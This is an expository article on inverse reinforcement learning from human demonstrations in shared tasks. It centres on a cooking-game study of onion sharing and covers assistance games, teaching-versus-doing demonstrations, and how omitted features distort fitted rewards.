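# Inverse reinforcement learning of reward functions from human demonstrations in shared tasks

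## What it means to infer a reward from behaviour in a shared task

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. A researcher records what an agent (a person, animal, robot or program) does, then looks for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and IRL assumes that the agent tries to maximise the total over time. Economists similarly infer what they call revealed preferences from purchases. That work typically deals with single choices, as AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out, while IRL deals with long sequences in which early choices affect later ones.

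The usual reason to infer a reward function from behaviour is that people find it very hard to write one down, but much easier to demonstrate the task. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays well away from the kerb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps prefers the middle lane, and trades these off without thinking about it. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither believed they could say with any confidence how much weight each consideration should get.

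Those weights mostly concern one driver's own trip. In a shared task, two or more agents act in the same environment and each one's actions affect the others' results. A cook who hands a colleague an onion loses time on their own soup, so a reward function that explains this action has to assign some value either to the colleague's soup or to some benefit the cook gets from helping. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, a University of Washington study, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded 300 people playing a cooking game of this sort and trained agents on the recordings to see whether the agents would learn how readily people share.

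### One chef in a kitchen

The game is a simplified version of Overcooked, a commercial video game in which chefs prepare orders against the clock. Two chefs each work in their own half of a kitchen. To make a soup, a chef puts three onions in a pot, fetches a bowl, fills it and delivers it for points. Either chef can leave an onion for the other on a counter between the two halves. For now, we assume the second chef stands still.

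A state is a full description of the kitchen at one instant: where each chef stands and faces, what each one holds, how many onions each pot contains, and whether an onion lies on the counter. An action is what the chef does next. *Mixture of personality improved spiking actor network for efficient multi-agent cooperation* uses an Overcooked set-up with six actions at every step: four directions, doing nothing, and an "interact" action for handling objects. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ when the chef takes action a in state s. These kitchens are fairly predictable, but the framework doesn't require that. In one of Abbeel and Ng's test worlds, a 128-by-128 grid, each attempted move had a 30% chance of failing and being replaced by a random one.

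Adding a reward function R, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor (below) gives a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the present state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, regardless of how the kitchen reached that state. The model's designer must include enough information in the state for this to hold. If soup cooks for 20 steps, for example, the state must include a timer as well as the fact that three onions are in the pot.

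A policy, π, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A chef who follows one leaves behind a trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of states and actions. The value of a policy is the total reward it brings in on average:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here E is the average over all random outcomes, and γ is the discount factor, a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t. For example, a soup worth 10 points that is 20 steps from delivery is worth about 8.2 points now if γ = 0.99, but about 1.2 if γ = 0.9. This matters for sharing because a chef who gives away an onion delays their own soup, and γ determines how much value the soup loses through the delay. A researcher who assumes the wrong γ will misjudge how much the chef gave up.

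### Three problems with different blanks

In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward and the learner has to find the policy. It tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts until its policy has a high value. If a chef were trained this way on only its own soup score, beside a partner who never repays a favour, it would learn to keep every onion, because giving one away takes time and earns nothing.

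Behaviour cloning uses ordinary supervised learning to copy recorded actions. It predicts what the person did in each state and uses no reward. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe it as simple but fragile, because the recordings contain a limited range of states and any change in the set-up makes this limitation worse. One of Abbeel and Ng's comparison methods was an extreme version that repeated the expert's action in any state where it had observed the expert and acted at random everywhere else.

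IRL uses the same recordings to infer a reward function. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) define the problem roughly as finding the reward function that best explains a set of recorded trajectories, given an MDP without its reward function. This takes more work than cloning because many methods must solve a reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward to find out what behaviour it leads to. In *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) give this as the reason researchers generally consider standard IRL less efficient than direct imitation.

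One reason to infer a reward rather than clone the behaviour is that people can inspect it. A clone of a generous chef encodes the generosity somewhere in a large collection of action probabilities, but nobody can locate it. A reward function over named properties of the kitchen is easier to examine. Oliveira and colleagues, for example, could compare two groups of players by the value that the players' fitted rewards assigned to the partner holding an onion. Yu and colleagues mention debugging as another use.

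The reward may also remain valid when the layout changes. If the stove is moved, a clone that learned to turn left after picking up an onion walks into a wall, but the reward for getting onions into the pot still applies, and reinforcement learning can find a new route to the pot. Arora and Doshi note that even a slight change, such as a different amount of noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy useless without changing the reward. The Washington group relied on this when they reused a reward from one kitchen in six altered ones without refitting it.

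Both answers assume that the fitted reward is close to the one the person actually had, but the classic guarantee is weaker. Abbeel and Ng call the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", but they offer this as a presupposition of the field, and their proof concerns performance. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of the state. Then two policies with the same discounted total of every feature earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm therefore only has to match the expert's totals, and they say that it may never find the expert's weights. Matching the totals is good enough for copying a driver on the same roads. It is much less reassuring for someone who wants to read the weights, or to reuse them in a kitchen with different walls, since a wrong reward can produce the right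 behaviour in one place and the wrong behaviour in another. If nobody intends to read or reuse the weights, cloning is probably the better choice.

### What a partner changes

When the second chef can also move, the next state depends on both chefs' actions. If an onion lies on the counter and the left chef does nothing for one step, the onion may still be there in the next state, or it may be in the right chef's hands. The transition function therefore needs both actions, P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), and each chef needs a reward function, R₁ and R₂. These changes turn the MDP into a Markov game, of which an MDP is the one-player case. Yu and colleagues trace this framework to Michael Littman's work in 1994.

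The bigger change is that neither player has a best policy until the other's policy is specified. If the left chef puts an onion on the counter, this helps if the right chef comes to collect it, but the trip is wasted if the right chef always walks to the far store. Game theorists therefore replace the single best policy with an equilibrium, such as a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing only their own policy. Yu and colleagues object that this assumes players never take an inferior action, which makes it a poor model for recordings of real people. They prefer a softer version in which better actions are more likely but worse ones still happen.

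IRL needs some such account of the partner before it can read anything into the recordings, and researchers have three main options.

The cheapest is to treat the partner as part of the environment. The researcher takes the right chef's policy π₂, averages over what the right chef might do, and gets an ordinary transition function for the left chef alone:

T₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), with the sum running over the partner's actions a₂.

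If the right chef picks up a waiting onion 70% of the time, then when the left chef does nothing, there is a 0.7 probability that the right chef will be holding an onion in the next state. The game becomes an MDP again, so any single-agent method will run on it. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, note that some multi-agent work simplifies the problem this way. The left chef's reward can still depend on how the partner is doing, because the state includes the partner's onion.

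The averaging is exact when the partner follows a fixed policy, which a scripted bot nearly does. Two people adjust to each other as they play, so π₂ drifts. Using a bot doesn't entirely remove the difficulty, because participants may not know the partner is a bot, and the Washington participants did not. Someone who shares in the hope of a returned favour believes the partner can respond, but a model with a fixed partner will treat giving as something the person values for itself.

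Another option is to give both players the same reward function. This suits a kitchen with a single team score, and both chefs' actions count as evidence about that one function. It is nearly useless for studying sharing, because it assumes that both chefs want the same thing, so we can only interpret a chef who hoards onions as making repeated mistakes. Villin and Dimitrakakis think most social interaction doesn't fit this model, since coworkers sometimes act selfishly and a chess player sometimes holds back.

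The remaining option is to infer a separate reward function for each player. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) does this, and its examples of players with different roles include Overcooked chefs. If the task is purely cooperative, the separate functions should be nearly identical, so researchers can infer a common goal from the recordings. Villin and Dimitrakakis add more structure by modelling each player's reward as their own result plus some weight times the partner's. With two players, the rewards are the same if both weights are 1, and the players are exact opponents if both weights are −1.

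With this extra freedom, the researcher must infer two functions and assume something about which equilibrium the players have reached. Motives also become harder to tell apart because, as Villin and Dimitrakakis warn, the same behaviour could come from a wish to help, harm or manipulate. A player may put an onion on the counter to help a partner or to block the counter. Still, this is the only one of the three models that represents the partner's own goals separately, which seems worth a good deal of extra difficulty if the question is how much people care about a partner's result.

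### From Russell's question to a working procedure

Russell (1998) introduced IRL in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, with modelling human and animal behaviour as one intended use. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised the many reward functions that make a given policy optimal and suggested choosing one that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. Abbeel and Ng shifted the aim in 2004 from finding the reward to performing as well as the expert. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a probabilistic model that could handle imperfect behaviour and tested it on more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Work on several agents began around 2010 with methods that could handle only small games.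 *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) extended imitation to larger Markov games, and Yu and colleagues recovered rewards in such games a year later. Theory has lagged behind, and *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still described the foundations as relatively underexplored. *MA-UITD* (2026), which infers rewards from recordings of social behaviour, aims to find a representative reward for each agent and does not claim to find the true one.

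In practice a study of this kind goes through four steps, and each can fail in its own way.

1. Researchers record demonstrations, logging the states and actions as people play. The recordings may cover only a small part of what can happen in the task, and then they contain no evidence about how people would act in the rest of it.
2. They choose the features that the reward function takes as input, such as whether the partner holds an onion. If they leave out something the players cared about, the fit will credit its influence to whichever remaining feature happens to go along with it.
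3. An algorithm fits the reward, adjusting it until a policy trained on it behaves like the people in the recordings. Many different rewards can pass that test, so the one that comes out depends partly on the algorithm and its settings.
4. Reinforcement learning turns the fitted reward into a policy for the agent. The training pushes the agent towards whatever the reward rates highest, and that can include states no player ever visited, where the rating is guesswork.

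## How human play becomes training data

To produce the file of states and actions that an IRL algorithm takes as input, researchers choose who plays, with whom and for what pay, and then which parts of the recording to keep. Oliveira and colleagues made most of these choices with one moment in mind, when a player holding an onion either cooks it or gives it away.

### Two unequal kitchens

Each chef in Oliveira and colleagues' game has a stove, a store of onions, a delivery point and a separate score. The left chef's onions are close to the stove, but the right chef has to walk to the far south-east corner to fetch one. The left chef can save the right chef this walk by leaving an onion on the counter between them, which the researchers call the "cooperation bridge". A chef earns 10 points for each soup they deliver, and the screen shows both scores and the time left.

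Participants first had to complete a tutorial by showing that they could move around, carry ingredients to the stove and deliver a soup. They then played three 60-second rounds with a scripted bot as their partner. In round 1 the participant had the easy left side, and the bot displayed an exclamation mark to call for help each time it walked past the bridge empty-handed. In round 2 they swapped sides. For a randomly chosen half of the participants, the bot left onions on the bridge, and for the rest it kept every onion. In round 3 the participants returned to the left side, and the bot again called for help. Participants could see into the other kitchen throughout, so the bot's disadvantage was obvious, as the University of Washington notes in its summary of the study.

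The scripted bot follows the same rules with every participant in round 1, so differences in sharing mostly come from the participants. A human partner might have sulked, stopped asking or returned the favour. However, the recordings don't show how people treat a partner who adapts to them.

Everyone received 2 dollars for about ten minutes, whatever their score, so players who gave away an onion lost points but no money. Oliveira and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that the difference between their two groups might change if players earned money for each soup. Flat pay also makes it harder to infer a reward, because a player who gives away onions could plausibly care a lot about the partner or very little about the points.

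### What the players did

Oliveira and colleagues recruited the 300 participants, all US adults, through three online platforms between November 2021 and September 2022. Of these, 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had described Latino Americans as more collectivist on average, so the researchers expected the Latino participants to share more.

In round 1, Latino participants shared more onions than White participants, averaging 0.24 per soup delivered compared with 0.14. That is roughly one onion for every four soups and one for every seven, respectively. The F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, was 11.81. If the groups were alike, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The difference was statistically significant only in round 1.

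Sharing varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.28, larger than the averages. Nobody can share fewer than zero onions, so many players must have shared little or nothing while some shared a lot. An earlier version of the paper, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), reported a gap between the groups of 0.40 standard deviations, which leaves a large overlap. Its linear model, which combined gender, age, race and political orientation, explained only 8% of the variance in sharing. Some of the remaining variance is probably noise from measuring a single minute of play. The groups also differed in gender balance, which makes it harder to attribute the gap to culture.

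Round 2 had a clearer effect. Participants whose partner had helped them shared about twice as many onions per soup in round 3 as in round 1 (F = 26.89), while those whose partner had kept everything showed no significant change (F = 0.61). Because chance determined who received help, this is stronger evidence of causation than the comparison between ethnic groups. It would be stronger still if the researchers had also reported a direct test of the difference between helped and unhelped participants.

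Being helped for a minute apparently doubled how much people gave. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each player arrives with a fixed willingness to share, which can simply be read from a recording.

### From 300 games to 2,958 traces

Throughout each round, the game software logged the kitchen layout, both chefs' actions, the time and the scores. The IRL algorithm did not receive most of this data.

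Oliveira and colleagues first dropped rounds 2 and 3. This suits their reward function, which takes only the current state of the kitchen as input. In round 3, a player who is passing on an earlier kindness may be in the same state as a player who never received any, so the state can't explain why one gives and the other doesn't. They could instead have added the history of play to the state, for instance by recording whether the partner had helped before. Leaving the history out keeps the training data simple but removes the largest effect in the experiment.

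From round 1, the researchers kept only the stretches in which the player carried an onion. Each trace starts when the player picks up an onion and ends when the player puts it on the bridge or in their own pot. They labelled traces that ended at the bridge "altruistic" and those that ended at the pot "non-altruistic". They explicitly assumed that behaviour after picking up an onion best represents the difference between the two groups.

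This removes fetching a bowl, filling it, delivering the soup and walking back for the next onion, along with most of the disadvantage of sharing. A player who gives away an onion may find their own soup one onion short as time runs out, but by then the trace has ended. The only disadvantage that can remain in the trace is a longer walk to the bridge than to the pot. Oliveira and colleagues group the original kitchen with layouts in which helping takes fewer steps than cooking, so giving away an onion can look like the easier choice in the extracted data.

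The last cut deleted every state in which the player did not move. Suppose one player picks up an onion, takes three steps, stands still for four timesteps while watching the partner struggle, and then takes two steps to the bridge. Another walks the same five steps without stopping. After the deletion, both players have the same sequence of positions, so any evidence the pause might have given of reluctance, or of waiting for a call for help, is lost. If the bot kept walking during those four timesteps, it now appears to jump across its kitchen from one state to the next. There is still a reasonable case for the deletion. Online players stop because their connection lags or because they are looking for a key, and an algorithm that treated these pauses as deliberate would assign reward to standing still.

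That left 2,958 traces, about ten per player, of which 476 (16%) were altruistic. These totals are hard to reconcile with the averages above. Players put the other 2,482 onions into their own pots, enough for at most about 827 soups at three onions each. Overall, they gave away at least 0.58 onions per soup, far more than either group's average, and Oliveira and colleagues don't discuss the gap. Part of the explanation may be that some players gave onions away but delivered no soup, so they have no ratio of onions to soups. If so, some of the most generous players are included in the training data but not in the published averages.

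The researchers then sorted the traces into four datasets. Each trace went into the altruistic or non-altruistic set, depending on where the onion ended up, and into the Latino or White set, depending on who was playing. The altruistic set, in which every onion goes to the partner, and the non-altruistic set, in which none does, are two extremes against which to compare the two groups.

### Pooling by group or clustering by behaviour

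Once the traces are pooled, nothing in the data links a trace to its player. For example, two kitchens might each have ten players who handle ten onions apiece. In the first, every player gives away one onion, while in the second, nine players keep all of theirs and the tenth gives away all ten. Both pools contain 100 traces, ten of them altruistic, so if the routes are similar, an IRL algorithm will fit about the same reward to each. An agent that gives away a tenth of its onions would resemble everyone in the first kitchen and nobody in the second. Pooling also gives more weight to quick players, because they leave more traces in 60 seconds.

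The large standard deviations suggest that the Washington players were closer to the uneven kitchen than to the even one. An alternative is to group people by how they act, which Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues had tried a decade earlier in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2014). They observed that people have many small preferences but follow only a few broad strategies when they work in a team. They wanted to find those strategies automatically and fit one reward function to each.

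In the main task, a person places screws in three positions and a robot drills them. During training, the 18 participants swapped roles with the robot to demonstrate how they would like it to drill. Each participant gave three demonstrations, for a total of 54 sequences of alternating human and robot actions.

The clustering algorithm gives each cluster a table with the probability that any given action follows any other. It starts with random tables, assigns each sequence to the table that makes it most probable, and then recalculates every table by counting the transitions in the sequences assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until no sequence changes cluster. Nikolaidis and colleagues ran the algorithm 20 times for each number of clusters from two to ten. They chose the number using the Bayesian information criterion, which measures how closely the clusters fit the data and subtracts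 a penalty for every extra parameter, because otherwise more clusters would nearly always score better.

A clustering algorithm sorted the participants into two types. "Safe" people wanted the robot to wait until all the screws were in place before drilling, and "efficient" people wanted it to drill each screw immediately. A human expert who labelled the participants without knowledge of the algorithm found the same two types, and the two sets of labels agreed 96.5% of the time. The researchers then ran Abbeel and Ng's algorithm separately on each cluster to get a reward function for each type.

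With a new partner, the robot must infer which reward applies. It keeps a probability for each type of partner, based on the person's demonstrations or their actions during the task, and chooses actions that do well given that uncertainty. Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this by leaving out one participant at a time, training on the other 17, and then simulating the left-out participant with increasing departures from the actions they had demonstrated. The robot's total reward held steady, while the total fell for an earlier method that learned only from that participant's demonstrations. The robot's total was also close to that of a model written by hand by an expert.

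This was a small study of an easy case. Waiting for all the screws and drilling each one straight away are very different patterns, and Nikolaidis and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to the clear separation between the types. Willingness to share may vary smoothly from person to person, which would make any boundary between "sharers" and "keepers" arbitrary. The study's reward functions also describe what people want a partner to do rather than how much they care about the partner's result.

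Still, clustering seems the better starting point for a study of sharing. A researcher could first group players by type and then count how many White and Latino players belong to each group. This would still answer the question about culture without assuming that everyone in an ethnic group has the same reward function. The Washington recordings may contain too little data for clustering, with only about ten short traces per person.

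### When people know that a machine is learning

The Washington participants had no particular reason to teach, because they did not know that their partner was a bot and their pay did not depend on what an agent might later learn from them. There is good evidence that people who share a kitchen with a real learning robot behave differently.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 10 dollars and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Participants responded to 24 offers of between 1 and 6 dollars, half of them supposedly from an AI and half from another person. Some participants were told that their answers would train an AI that they would meet in a later session, and a webcam icon reminded them of this. They rejected more low offers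 (3 dollars or less) than the control group did, although each rejection meant giving up a possible bonus.

Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether participants were only protecting their own future interests. Some were told that only other people would face the AI. They rejected low offers about as often as those who expected to face it themselves, and both groups did so more than the controls. The bonus was only 5% of one randomly chosen round, and rejecting a low offer could cost at most 15 cents, so people might be less principled with more money at stake. But an IRL algorithm fitted to these choices as if they were ordinary play would overestimate how much the participants usually mind an unfair split.

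Recording people after the training is over may not fix this. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), participants who had trained an AI came back to play again and were told that their answers would no longer train anything. They kept rejecting unfair offers as before. The paper covers five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. (WashU is Washington University in St. Louis, which is not the university that ran the cooking game.)

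*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that natural behaviour is often a bad lesson for a robot learning what a person values, and that a well-designed robot should expect more instructive behaviour. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible, for example, never shows the robot where the spare beans are or what to do when the pot has been on the hot plate too long. This view is nearly the opposite of that of a researcher who wants natural behaviour and treats a performance as contamination.

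A cooperative IRL game is a Markov game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, R(s, a₁, a₂; θ). In state s, the human takes action a₁ and the robot takes action a₂, while θ represents the human's preferences, such as the weights on different outcomes. The human knows θ. The robot starts with only a probability distribution over possible values of θ and updates that distribution while watching the human act. The game needs no separate bonus for teaching or learning, because the human benefits when the robot acts on the right θ. It can therefore be worthwhile for the human to give up some reward now to make θ clearer.

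Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so that the human very slightly prefers staples. An expert working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects expert behaviour would then infer that θ is below 0.5, take the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the human values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of the human's output by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

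Two staples followed by the robot's 90 are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. The human should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.55). An expert working alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

The benefit of giving a clearer lesson depends largely on the robot making many more items than the human. If the robot made only two, the human would gain little. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore prove only that in some games, expert behaviour is not the human's best response to a robot that expects it. They draw the broader practical conclusion that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, even if those demonstrations earn somewhat less reward.

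Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also measured the benefit of instructive demonstrations in a simulated navigation task. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time. The robot then started from a random position and had to collect reward without help. The reward was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features of the robot's location. The robot inferred the weights with maximum entropy IRL, which matches the demonstrations while leaving behaviour otherwise as random as possible. The study compared an expert demonstrator, which maximised its own reward, with an instructive one, which also tried to visit places in proportions that would lead the robot to the true weights.

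In the example map, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and almost nothing else. The instructive demonstrator visited both areas of high reward, and the robot's estimate of the rewards across the map was much more accurate. Across 500 randomly drawn rewards, instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures: the reward the robot lost through its mistakes, the error in the inferred reward, and the difference in the behaviour it implied (F above 962 for each). The demonstrator was a program that knew which algorithm the robot was using, so these results estimate what good teaching could achieve, and people may teach much less well.

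People do seem to teach when someone will learn from their play. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments from 2016 in which participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points when stepped on. Some participants played only for their own points. Others also received the points of a second person, who would watch their path and use what they learned on a different grid. Participants who were only playing took efficient routes. Those who were showing went out of their way to walk on safe colours, stayed on them when plain white tiles were available, and sometimes looped back and forth between two safe colours.

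Ho and colleagues model this as reasoning about an observer. The observer sees a path and works out how probable each reward is, on the assumption that the demonstrator is just doing the task. The person showing then prefers paths that make the true reward probable in the observer's mind:

P(path | true reward) ∝ P(true reward | path)^α

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger α means that the teacher picks the most informative paths more consistently. Ho and colleagues found that even a standard IRL algorithm, which does not model teaching, recovered the tile rewards more accurately from people who were showing than from people who were doing. Whether deliberate demonstrations are worse data therefore depends on what the person is trying to convey, which may be the reward they actually have or, as in the ultimatum game, the behaviour they would like the machine to adopt.

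Cooperative IRL is now usually called assistance games, and the main obstacle to using it has been computation. The original paper reduced the problem to planning for a single agent that tracks the robot's beliefs about θ, which is far easier than the general two-agent case but still hard. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies mostly used small grids with about ten or fewer possible values for the reward parameters, whereas its own environment has around 10^400. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still describes full planning over beliefs as intractable while a robot is running, and looks for strategies that need less computation. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the human and the assistant interact repeatedly. All of this work assumes that the human and the machine have the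 same goal. The two chefs in the cooking game have separate scores, so the theory is more useful for deciding how to record demonstrations for an agent than for explaining why one chef gives another an onion.

A designer still has to decide whether the algorithm should read a demonstration as a lesson. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse: taking a teacher literally, or treating someone who is just doing the task as a teacher. They proved that the second is at least as bad in any game where both sides receive the same payoff. Write U(human, robot) for that payoff. Then

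U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(doer, literal) ≥ U(doer, pedagogic)

where a "literal" robot expects a doer and a "pedagogic" robot expects a teacher. The left inequality holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a doer would. The right one holds because the literal robot is the best response to a doer, so no other robot can do better with one.

When Milli and Dragan tried both robots on the coloured-tile data, the literal one did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. They attribute this to people varying in how much they teach, which hurts the performance of a robot that expects careful teaching more. For example, if a player in the kitchen is only trying to make soup and cooks every onion for a minute, a literal robot infers that the player probably prefers cooking to sharing. A robot that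 expects a lesson may conclude that the player is warning it never to share.

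## Choosing the features by hand

A reward function can only reward what its inputs register. Before fitting one, a researcher has to turn each state of the kitchen into a list of numbers, the features, written φ(s). In the simplest kind of reward function, each feature has a weight and the reward is the weighted sum:

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₙφₙ(s)

Researchers still use this form, largely because people can read the result. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits weights to a fixed set of behavioural features. The method raises a feature's weight if the fitted policy shows less of that feature than the recorded behaviour does, and lowers it if the policy shows more. The set includes products of features, so the value of an action can depend on the circumstances.

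Suppose the reward in a cooking game has three yes/no features: the player holds an onion, an onion lies on the bridge, and the player's pot contains an onion. Their weights are 0, 0.3 and 1. A player with one onion in the pot leaves the next one on the bridge with 50 seconds to go, so the features are (0, 1, 1) and the reward is 1.3. If the player does this with 5 seconds to go, when it is too late for the onion to become part of a soup, the features and reward are the same. No choice of weights can give the two cases different rewards, even though the player gave something up only in the first.

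Combining the features with a more flexible formula doesn't help. Oliveira and colleagues passed their features through a small neural network instead of adding them up, but a network also gives the same output whenever it gets the same inputs. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that the choice of features limits which rewards an algorithm can learn, however powerful the function that combines them.

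### The 18 inputs of the cooking game

Oliveira and colleagues describe each state with 18 numbers, taken from the point of view of the chef on the left:

| Input | Numbers | What the reward can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Position relative to the onion store | 2 | How far the chef is from fresh onions |
| Position relative to the bridge | 2 | How close the chef is to the place for gifts |
| Position relative to the stove | 2 | How close the chef is to their own pot |
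| Orientation | 4 | Which way the chef faces |
| Place on the shortest path to the stove, onion in hand | 4 | Progress towards cooking the onion |
| Onion on bridge | 1 | Whether a gift is waiting |
| Onions in pot | 1 | Whether the chef has started a soup |
| Agent has onion | 1 | Whether the chef is carrying an onion |
| Other agent has onion | 1 | Whether the partner is carrying an onion |

The positions are coordinates on the game's grid. Orientation has one number for each compass direction, set to 1 for the direction the chef is facing and 0 for the others. The path input uses the same coding for the four squares that lead from the onion store to the stove.

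The last four inputs are yes/no answers. This makes "onions in pot" rather crude, because a soup takes three onions and the reward can't treat the first differently from the third. "Agent has onion" hardly varies in the training data, since the traces cover only the time the player is carrying an onion.

Only two inputs, "onion on bridge" and "other agent has onion", relate to the partner. No input records where the partner is, how full its pot is or how many soups it has delivered, so the reward can't assign value to the partner's soup, only to an onion that might go into one.

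The inputs also leave out the scores, the clock, the bot's calls for help and its earlier actions, such as whether it collected the last onion, all of which players could see. Some players may have shared only while they were ahead, but without the scores they look the same as players who shared regardless. Without the clock, the two gifts above get the same reward. Most of the missing items are plausible reasons for sharing, which is the behaviour the study is about. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for inferring preferences from behaviour, says that features inevitably miss things the expert cared about. That is a fair defence of any single omission, but a weaker one for leaving out so many likely reasons. The game software logged the scores and the time, so adding those two would have been easy.

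### A path to the stove but none to the bridge

The walk to the stove has four inputs of its own, but the walk to the bridge has none. Oliveira and colleagues don't discuss this difference, so we can only infer its effect on the fitted reward from the feature table.

With these inputs, the network can assign a separate reward to each square on the way to the stove. To do the same for the way to the bridge, it has to learn the route from the coordinates. It can do this, but it has fewer examples to learn from, since only about one trace in six ends at the bridge. Steps towards the stove will therefore probably get a higher and more consistent reward than steps towards the bridge.

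This would affect the study's main measure, the sharing ratio, which divides the average fitted reward along a path that gives an onion away by the average along a path that cooks it. Suppose both averages would be 0.5 without the path inputs, for a ratio of 1. If the path inputs add 0.1 to every step of the cooking path, the ratio falls to 0.83 even though nobody played differently. Both ethnic groups' rewards use the same inputs, so the asymmetry probably pushes both ratios in the same direction and doesn't necessarily create a gap between them. Because of the asymmetry, though, a ratio below 1 is poor evidence that people preferred cooking to sharing.

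Another problem with the path input is that it doesn't describe a plausible goal. A player might want soup, points or a happier partner, but is unlikely to value standing on the shortest path to the stove for its own sake. The researchers worked out what efficient cooking looks like and built it into the reward function as an input. The fitted reward may therefore partly copy the behaviour it is supposed to explain. This weakens the usual argument for preferring IRL to behaviour cloning, which is that a reward still applies when the layout changes. If the stove moves, someone has to redraw the shortest path. Removing the path input, or adding a matching one for the bridge, would show how much it matters.

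### When a weight measures something else

If a feature is omitted, its effect tends to end up in the weight of a correlated one. The simplest example is a single choice between giving an onion away and cooking it. Under maximum entropy IRL, the odds of giving are e raised to the reward for giving minus the reward for cooking. If giving is worth 1 less than cooking, the odds are about 0.37 to 1, so the player gives away about 27% of their onions.

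A hypothetical player responds only to calls for help, giving away half of their onions when the bot has just called and 5% otherwise. They pick up 40 onions just after a call, 10 when the bot is empty-handed but hasn't called, and 50 when the bot is carrying something. When the call is one of the features, the fit correctly gives it a weight of 2.94 and gives the bot's empty hands a weight of zero.

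Without the call, the algorithm only has data on whether the bot's hands were empty. On average, the player gave away 20.5 of 50 onions (41%) when the bot's hands were empty and 2.5 of 50 (5%) when they weren't. The fit now gives a weight of 2.58 to leaving an onion for an empty-handed partner, a feature this player doesn't care about. The fitted reward predicts the right number of gifts in the original kitchen, so the error doesn't show there. But in a kitchen where partners can't call for help, an agent trained on this reward would give an onion to an empty-handed partner 41% of the time, compared with 5% for the player.

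The Washington data could contain a version of this error. The bot called only when it was empty-handed, and the inputs include what it was holding but not whether it called. On a scale where onions in the pot are worth 1, having the partner hold an onion is worth 0.27 in the reward fitted to Latino players and 0.08 in the one fitted to White players. Oliveira and colleagues relate this difference to how much the groups shared. It could also partly reflect how the groups responded to calls, and the 18 inputs give no way to separate the two explanations.

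A different failure occurs when two features always appear together. Suppose the recordings continue until the partner has collected the gift, and the partner always collects it. Every gift then activates two features, "onion on bridge" with weight w₁ and "other agent has onion" with weight w₂. If cooking an onion is worth 2 and players give away 27% of their onions, giving must be worth 1. So w₁ + w₂ = 1, and the recordings give no further information about either weight.

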